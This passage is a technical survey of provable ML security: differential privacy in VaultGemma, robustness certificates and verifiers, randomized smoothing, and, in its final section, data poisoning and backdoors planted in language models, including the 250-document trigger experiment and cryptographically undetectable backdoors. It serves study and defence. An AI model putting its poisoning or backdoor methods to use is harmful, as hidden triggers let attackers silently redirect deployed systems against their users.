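The approximation from the worked example can greatly underestimate ε, as it does for VaultGemma. The model's 13 trillion training tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so q is about 0.00004. With Google's noise multiplier of 0.614, the formula gives a μ of about 0.05 and an ε of about 0.3, while Google calculated an ε of 2.0 with a more exact method. With so little noise and such rare sampling, much of the risk comes from very unlikely events, which the formula barely accounts for.

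To test for memorisation, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had produced some. This result is consistent with the guarantee, although the test covered only a small part of the training data.

The loss of quality is considerable. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model without differential privacy, and the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 from 2019. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which used FactScore, a measure of the share of correct claims in a model's text.

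| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| FactScore, texts about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| FactScore, texts about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as models from five years earlier that were trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older training data and methods of Gemma 2.

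A hospital can protect its own letters without starting from VaultGemma by taking an ordinary open-weight model and using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which needs far less computing power. The guarantee then covers only the letters, so the model may still repeat personal details from the text it was originally trained on. With only several thousand letters, the hospital would also have to accept more noise relative to its data than in the worked example, or train for fewer steps.

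## Bounds on errors caused by altered inputs

A robustness certificate bounds how much an altered input can change a trained model's answer, whereas differential privacy bounds how much one training record can change the model itself. An attacker can often make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by adding carefully chosen noise that is too faint for a person to notice. For some networks, a program can prove that no such adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given input. For larger networks, a statistical method can show this at a stated confidence. These guarantees are harder to define for text because it is hard to say what the distance should measure.

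### The claim to be certified

A certificate for one input x and a limit ε guarantees that the model gives the same label to x and to every altered input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may change every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5.

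A certificate for one distance, such as ℓ2, may guarantee little about changes measured by another, such as ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. Changing each of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 but an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate with a limit of 1 doesn't cover this change.

A certificate also doesn't show that the original answer is right. For example, a model that sent every letter to cardiology would be perfectly robust, even though it would misroute letters meant for other departments. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate.

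### Attack testing

Attacking a model is much easier than proving anything about it. A typical attack calculates how each number in the input affects the model's error, moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that increases that error, pulls the result back inside the limit, and repeats. If the label changes, the tester has disproved robustness for that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove robustness because a better attack might still succeed.

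AutoAttack, the usual test for image models, combines three attacks that use the model's gradients with a fourth, Square Attack, that needs only its outputs. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found almost all of them less robust than claimed, some by more than ten percentage points.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026 the best model for CIFAR-10 classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ordinary model scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Three published defences scored between 89% and 94% on unaltered images but below 0.3% under attack.

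Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. It measured an accuracy of 75.28% for one defence, MeanSparse, which would have put it first on the RobustBench leaderboard, but an attack adapted to that defence reduced the figure to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when testers reran two of AutoAttack's attacks, restarting Square Attack 30 times. The paper behind the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit adapted attacks for this reason.

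An attack gives an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower limit. One older model on the leaderboard has both. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, and the model's developers proved a lower limit of 32.24%, so its robust accuracy lies between the two. Few models have such a narrow gap, and achieving it lowered this model's accuracy on unaltered images, which is only 44.73%.

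### Interval bounds for a tiny network

Suppose a very small letter sorter measures two features of each letter, a and b. Its two hidden neurons calculate

h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a),

where ReLU, the most common non-linear step in image networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. The score is s = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂, and the letter goes to cardiology if s is positive.

For a letter with a = b = 0.5, the score is 0.3. To find out whether an attacker who changes each feature by up to 0.1 can redirect the letter, a verifier can pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

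1. Both a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Both a − b and b − a therefore lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. After ReLU, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.2.
4. The score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1 and at most 0.3.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation doesn't prove the claim. It doesn't disprove it either, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 0.2. Whenever one is positive, the other is 0, so the lowest possible score is 0.1. Interval bounds are fast to compute, but they ignore the relationship between neurons that depend on the same input.

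### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation keeps much of this connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.1, which meets it at both ends of the range. So

h₁ ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.1 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(b − a) + 0.1.

When the verifier adds these, a and b cancel, leaving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2. The score is therefore at least 0.1, so the letter provably goes to cardiology.

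Where a neuron raises the score, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU instead. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The open-source PyTorch library auto_LiRPA calculates linear bounds for many kinds of network, including transformers, and can optimize the slopes by gradient ascent.

In a large network, the small gaps between lines and curves add up, and the final bound may become too loose to be useful. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, built on auto_LiRPA, then uses branch-and-bound. It picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and bounds the two cases separately. In the example, even interval bounds are tight enough after one such split. If a is at least b, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds when b is larger.

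If either case remains unproved, the verifier splits it again. The number of cases can double each time, so 30 undecided ReLUs could produce more than a billion cases. Tools like alpha-beta-CROWN speed this up by processing many cases at once on a GPU and discarding each case as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove it. With unlimited time, the method would settle every verification question about a ReLU network, apart from rounding problems. In practice, the verifier often runs out of time and reports "unknown".

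### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track questions (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came a close second.

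The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on six of the 24 main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Numbers in each input | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision warnings) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
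| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network, but some of its questions let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers have only two or three layers, yet more than a third of their questions remained unresolved at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU is. The benchmark's designers had also removed the questions that a simple method could prove.

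Branching seems to contribute a lot. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, used auto_LiRPA's linear bounds without branching and produced 544 proofs. It also ran without a GPU, so branching doesn't explain the whole difference.

The competition can miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called Act claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and received full marks. The designers of those questions had filtered out images with known adversarial examples, so a false claim would have been hard to expose. Act's proofs may be valid, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A team that needs a dependable proof should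 run more than one verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works for much larger models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, has the model label them all, and returns the most common label.

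Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 distance below

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ from the privacy calculations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28.

Since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the runner-up's probability, pB, is at most 1 − pA. Most researchers use this limit instead of estimating pB, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With a tighter limit of 0.05 on pB, the full formula would give 0.73.

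The formula works because altering the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies without changing its shape. The winning label's share falls most when a straight boundary separates the copies with that label from the rest and the attacker shifts the input directly towards the boundary. A shift of length r then lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers it from 90% to about 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

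Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a typical set-up, in which the system draws 100 noisy copies of the input to find the likely top label, then 10,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. If 9,100 of the 10,000 get that label, the lower bound is about 0.90. If the bound is below 0.5, the system gives no certificate.

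The confidence level applies to each certificate separately. A service that issued 10,000 certificates a day at 99.9% confidence could expect up to ten a day to have too large a radius. The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, pA is only 0.9993, which limits R to 1.60 when σ is 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 1.9. A larger σ raises it more, but makes the images harder to recognise.

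Each certificate takes a lot of computation because every noisy copy has to go through the model. Many recent systems first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. For ImageNet, a large set of full-size photographs, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) runs a denoiser with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million weights 10,000 times each for one image. At 1,000 copies a second, this would take ten seconds. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) describes a model that needs less computation, about as much per copy as the older methods without diffusion.

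The guarantee covers the vote across noisy runs of the model, not any single run. If a team certifies a model this way but deploys it without the noise to save time, the guarantee does not apply.

### Certified and tested accuracy

A third method builds the limit into the network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the output can't change by more than the input does. A single run then gives the certificate, because the winning label's lead determines the radius. Keeping the bound tight is difficult because the bounds for individual layers multiply. If the best available bound allows each of ten layers to double a distance, the bound for the whole network is a factor of 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Its largest network has two billion weights.

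The table lists some of the best published results. The proofs for the ℓ∞ limits used alpha-beta-CROWN to check networks trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the randomized smoothing results.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Evidence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy within the limit | Source |
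|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Attack test | 93.7% | At most 73.7% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Proof | 57.2% | At least 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Proof | 83.5% | At least 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Proof | 92.7% | At least 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Proof | 57.0% | At least 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
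| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Proof | 41.0% | At least 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Statistical bound | 79% | About 64% | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* |

On ImageNet, adversarially trained models have kept at least 47% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller ℓ∞ limit usual for that dataset, 4/255.

Models with provable error bounds at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 mislabel over 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, an error rate too high for most products. Randomized smoothing loses much less accuracy and certifies almost three times as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt at an ℓ2 limit of 1, but it runs the model thousands of times per image instead of once.

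The certified changes are also small. An ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet photograph, moves each value by about two-thirds of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker could instead apply the whole change to one colour value of one pixel, moving it from 0 to 255.

### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Most verifiers prove claims about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so its results can depend on the order of additions, as in the earlier examples.

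In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find adversarial examples for networks that a verifier had declared robust. The following year Jiankai Jin, Olga Ohrimenko and Benjamin Rubinstein found inputs to linear classifiers and neural networks that lie just inside a certified radius but for which rounding changes the answer.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine. One contains a neuron that adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ from left to right. 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the 1 and gives 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. They added this neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits so that an output of 1 changed the classifier's answers. With the same weights, accuracy was 98.11% in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic.

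The outputs of other versions depended on the order of additions. On a GPU running PyTorch, one version was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed them in batches of ten. A team could therefore test such a model in batches, find nothing wrong, and deploy it in a service that handles one request at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested these networks with eight verifiers, including an earlier version of alpha-beta-CROWN, in ten configurations. Every configuration detected the easiest of the triggers based on the order of additions. All ten missed the trigger based on precision and the hardest order-based trigger, though that order-based trigger didn't activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried.

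An attacker designed the weights of these networks. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes a score very little, so a proof with a large margin will probably hold on real hardware, but a team verifying a stranger's model can't rely on this.

The most direct remedy is to verify the calculation that the server actually performs. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds are reliable if the server always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. The batch-invariant routines described earlier would help keep the server's order fixed. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, which probably takes too much computation for large networks. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

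The verifier itself can also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier whose code comes with a machine-checked proof. The paper also reports errors found in the design and code of earlier certifiers. The proof rules out rounding errors in the certifying function, but some floating-point problems remain elsewhere. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point problems in certificates of the kind LipNeXt uses.

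VNN-COMP's organisers changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Previously, a counterexample's input could lie slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a claim while another "refuted" it, and both would be right. Now the input must be within the range exactly, with no tolerance. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival's proof.

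### Certificates for language models

Words can't be changed gradually the way a photograph can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers have tried two workarounds.

One approach is to certify a small classifier that works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP does this for questions to medical chatbots and for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn each rewording into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier must then prove that every point in the box gets the same label.

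Alpha-beta-CROWN settled each of these 1,080 questions within 20 seconds, but the answers are hard to interpret. A counterexample is an embedding in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the box, and an attacker may think of others. The proof also covers only the final classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger language model that produces the embeddings.

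The other approach adapts randomized smoothing by hiding or deleting random words instead of adding noise. Suppose the hospital's system keeps 10 randomly chosen words from a 100-word letter, masks the rest, and repeats this thousands of times. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that a given copy contains none of them is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.727.

The attacker can therefore influence at most 27.3% of the votes. If at least 78% of the copies of the original letter go to cardiology, no replacement of three words can remove cardiology's majority. The drawback is that the sorter has to work from ten words at a time.

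Recent work tries to make such methods more practical. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the rate at which it deletes words. *CluCERT* (2025) filters the text first and aims to certify larger changes with less computation than earlier word-masking methods. A certificate for filtered text depends on what the filter keeps, so a deployer should check that an attacker can't make the filter remove something important.

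For models that accept both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies answers against changes to the image but not to the text. Standard smoothing would need tens or hundreds of thousands of model runs per input, so the paper also studies how far this number can be reduced. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the method to several kinds of change at once. When a model writes free text, the system must also reduce each answer to a label, such as harmful or harmless, and errors in this labelling weaken the guarantee.

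The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a letter's meaning has changed. Replacing one word turns "no sign of heart failure" into "clear sign of heart failure", which may change the right department for the letter. A certificate for one changed word would guarantee that the sorter sends both versions to the same department. But if a secretary reworded the entire letter without changing its meaning, the certificate wouldn't apply.

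### Whether small changes are the right threat

Critics similarly object to certificates for images because an attacker who controls the input has no reason to stay within a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance of the original, unless the change has to escape a human's notice. A sticker on a road sign or a photograph from an unusual angle changes many pixels by a large amount. The full title of *Position* (2025) states that certified robustness does not yet imply model security.

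Verifiers can handle more realistic changes, but usually within narrow limits. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a robot's vision model still recognises an object when the camera moves. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 cases, but the camera movements are about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 cases, but their proofs cover only the slants that the generative model can produce.

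The objection is much weaker when the inputs are a few physical measurements. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can state directly which warnings are acceptable in which situations. The verifier then checks whole ranges of possible flights rather than small changes to a recorded one. It found violations in 47 of the 186 cases, which engineers could correct before anyone flew with the system.

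Letters from the public are at the other extreme, because nobody can list in advance what people might write. A certificate for three changed words would protect the hospital's sorter against a few typing errors, but not against a letter written from scratch to mislead it.

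## Poisoned training data and planted backdoors

A robustness certificate limits what an altered input can do, but the model may have learned the wrong behaviour from poisoned training data. If somebody adds a few hundred letters to the hospital's training set, all containing the same unusual phrase and labelled "billing", the trained sorter will send any letter with that phrase to billing, regardless of the rest of its content. The hospital's signature on the file is still valid, because the weights are the ones its training produced. The file loads safely, because the backdoor consists of ordinary numbers. Tests on normal post don't reveal the backdoor, because the phrase almost never occurs there.

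A data supplier can change only the training examples. The model's maker also controls the training code, the random numbers and the finished weights, so it can hide a backdoor much better. The draft standard prEN 18282 calls for measures against both poisoned data and poisoned base models, but the guarantees available against each differ a good deal.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

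The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size received about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

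Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. This behavior is fairly harmless, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further fine-tuning. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. With 250, the perplexity of the models' text rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already means the text is visibly damaged.

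The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model. That model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection.

When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples was again the most important factor. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A hospital therefore can't rely on a large set of clean letters to offset a few hundred poisoned ones.

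The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and earlier studies have conflicting results on this. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. More complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in one situation, might need more examples. The researchers also put the documents straight into the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the model maker's filters.

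### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest model maker can plant an undetectable backdoor, under standard cryptographic assumptions. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The result has two versions, which differ in how much of the model the person looking for the backdoor can see.

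The first version works for any model, but it hides the backdoor only from people who can do no more than send the model queries. The maker adds a hidden signature check. With the toy RSA key from earlier (product 33, public exponent 3), the model would hash most of the input, read a number from inconspicuous details in the rest, and check whether this number is a valid signature. If the hash is 4, the number 16 activates the backdoor, because 16³ leaves remainder 4. The maker, who knows the secret exponent, can turn any input into a trigger. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, which is practically impossible with a real key. The backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden from someone who has the weights and model code, because they may notice the extra check.

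The second version stays hidden even from someone who has the architecture, weights and training data. It works for certain algorithms that learn from random features, meaning features calculated with random numbers. The maker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers in a way no efficient test can detect.

The proof doesn't extend to the ordinary training of a language model in PyTorch, so the paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad for a deployer who has the weights. The proof does show that a clean inspection can't be a general guarantee that a model has no backdoor, and that checking the data and code isn't enough if the model's maker chose the random numbers.

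### Reconstructing or removing a backdoor

Data suppliers can't hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training can install the rule only by learning it from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

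Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both did no better than chance when the secret relied on a hard cryptographic problem.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger activating the backdoor. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate attack testing or from investigations after an incident, but a hospital that has never seen a triggered letter has no examples to start from. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that a model's maker writes directly into the weights.

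A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by running the model on random inputs and calculating the wanted answer from the outputs. Suppose a model should multiply by 3 and keep the last two digits, but has a backdoor that gives a wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 58, and runs the model on 58 and on 58 + 7 = 65. The model returns 74 and 95. The difference is 21, the correct answer for 7, although the user never ran the model on 7.

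Each of the two questions the model receives looks random, so a backdoor that affects one input in 100 spoils the result at most 2% of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer reduces the error rate further. The method needs no access to the weights, but it relies on a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs, which a task like sorting letters does not obviously have.

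### Partitioning and voting

A team that controls its own training can guarantee that a small number of poisoned examples won't change an answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe the basic method:

1. A hash of each training example determines which group it joins.
2. The team trains one sub-model on each group, using a repeatable procedure so that the same group always produces the same sub-model.
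3. All the sub-models vote on each new input, and the most common answer wins.

Adding an example changes only one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 60 of 100 sub-models predict A and 40 predict B. At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote from A to B, reducing A's lead by two.

| Poisoned examples added | Votes for A, at worst | Votes for B, at worst | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
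| 0 | 60 | 40 | A |
| 9 | 51 | 49 | A |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| 11 | 49 | 51 | B |

A therefore wins no matter which nine examples the attacker adds. If two of them land in the same group, they still change only one vote. Replacing an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, which can affect two groups, so this vote is safe against only four replacements.

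The same reasoning applies if the training data is already poisoned. If the vote is 60 to 40 and the data contains at most nine poisoned examples, training without them would also have produced A. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this also protects against backdoor triggers, provided the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data.

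Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. A prediction needs a lead of about 1,000 votes to withstand 500 additions, so there must be at least that many sub-models. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among them leaves at most about 60 for each. That is enough for simple digits, but photographs are harder to learn from so few examples.

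Training the sub-models takes about as much total computation as training one model of the same size, because each sub-model sees only a fraction of the data. Running them takes far more computation than running one model, since every sub-model processes every input. To withstand 250 poisoned letters, the hospital would need at least 500 sub-models. With 5,000 letters, each sub-model would learn from about ten. If all the sub-models started from the same downloaded language model, a backdoor in that model could also change all their votes at once.

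*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each training example in several sub-models. Better voting may not add much more. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if they use the most data-efficient learning method, but this depends on a conjecture that the paper doesn't prove in general.

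### Proofs of training

A deployer who didn't train the model might ask its maker to prove how it was made. As explained earlier, a signed data record can't prove that alone. Neither can the more detailed ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which also records a commitment to the weights after each step or at chosen checkpoints.

One solution is to let outsiders repeat the training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps. Their software fixes the order of additions, the rounding and the random numbers, so a step gives identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so they plan to have many volunteers check a few steps each.

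Auditors must check every step for the run's final hash to prove that Donaghy and colleagues trained the model as declared, although they say the hash "definitively proves" it. If the maker had slipped one undeclared document into each of 250 steps and auditors repeated a random 1% of all steps, they would miss every altered step with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. Auditors would be less likely to catch documents concentrated in a few steps, although Souly and colleagues found that concentrated poison is less effective and so requires more documents.

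The run cost about five times as much as it would have with optimised PyTorch. Partly for this reason, the team trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 50.1 across ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo 2.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a method that takes less computation and can keep the training data private. The software records a fingerprint of the weights at each step and repeats a random 1% of steps during training. It detected undeclared data almost every time at the poisoning levels known to work, and added at most 19% to training time for a model with 2.02 billion weights. But the practical version provides a much weaker basis for trust than a public replay, because it runs a disguised program on the maker's own computer and assumes that the maker can't copy or alter it.

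For outsourced fine-tuning, *ReplayAudit* (2026) also repeats selected steps, but the provider has to reveal the weights and examples used in them.

Zero-knowledge proofs can keep both secret. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, cover any number of training steps with one proof that takes about a tenth of a second to check. Producing the proof takes 22 minutes per step of 16 images, so one pass through 50,000 images would take 48 days. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, handled much larger models by proving a type of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such a proof to a committed dataset and an agreed method for choosing examples. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that their system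 can combine the proofs of single steps into one for the whole run.

| Source | Evidence | Largest model | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 10 million weights | Any number of steps | 22 minutes per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion | One fine-tuning step on one example | 2–4 minutes, plus 3–9 minutes for commitments |
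| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Zero-knowledge proof | Not reported | A fine-tuning run | 17–31 seconds per step |
| Liu and Sharma | Signed record and sampled replay | 2.02 billion | Training, with 1% of steps repeated | Up to 19% more time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Public replay | 1.61 billion | All of pretraining, if auditors check every step | About 5 times ordinary training |

The largest model with a proof of any part of its training has 13 billion weights, and that proof covers only one step. No zero-knowledge proof yet covers the full pretraining of a large language model. *zkLLMPoT* avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving only how well a finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. This test wouldn't expose a backdoor unless the auditor's text happened to include the trigger.

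Even a perfect proof of training rules out only some attacks:

| Attack | Would a proof or replay of every step rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The maker adds undeclared documents | Yes |
| The maker edits the weights after training | Yes, if the deployer compares the final hash |
| The maker tampers with the random numbers | Only if the proof also fixes how they are generated |
| Somebody poisons documents in the declared dataset | No |
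| The maker starts from a backdoored base model | No, unless the base model has its own proof |

Poison in the declared dataset is the hardest case for large models. Open-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, about 90% of them from two collections of web pages. If 250 of these were poisoned, every step would still pass the audit. Publishing the data at least lets others search for the poison, and a signed record would help them find affected models afterwards.

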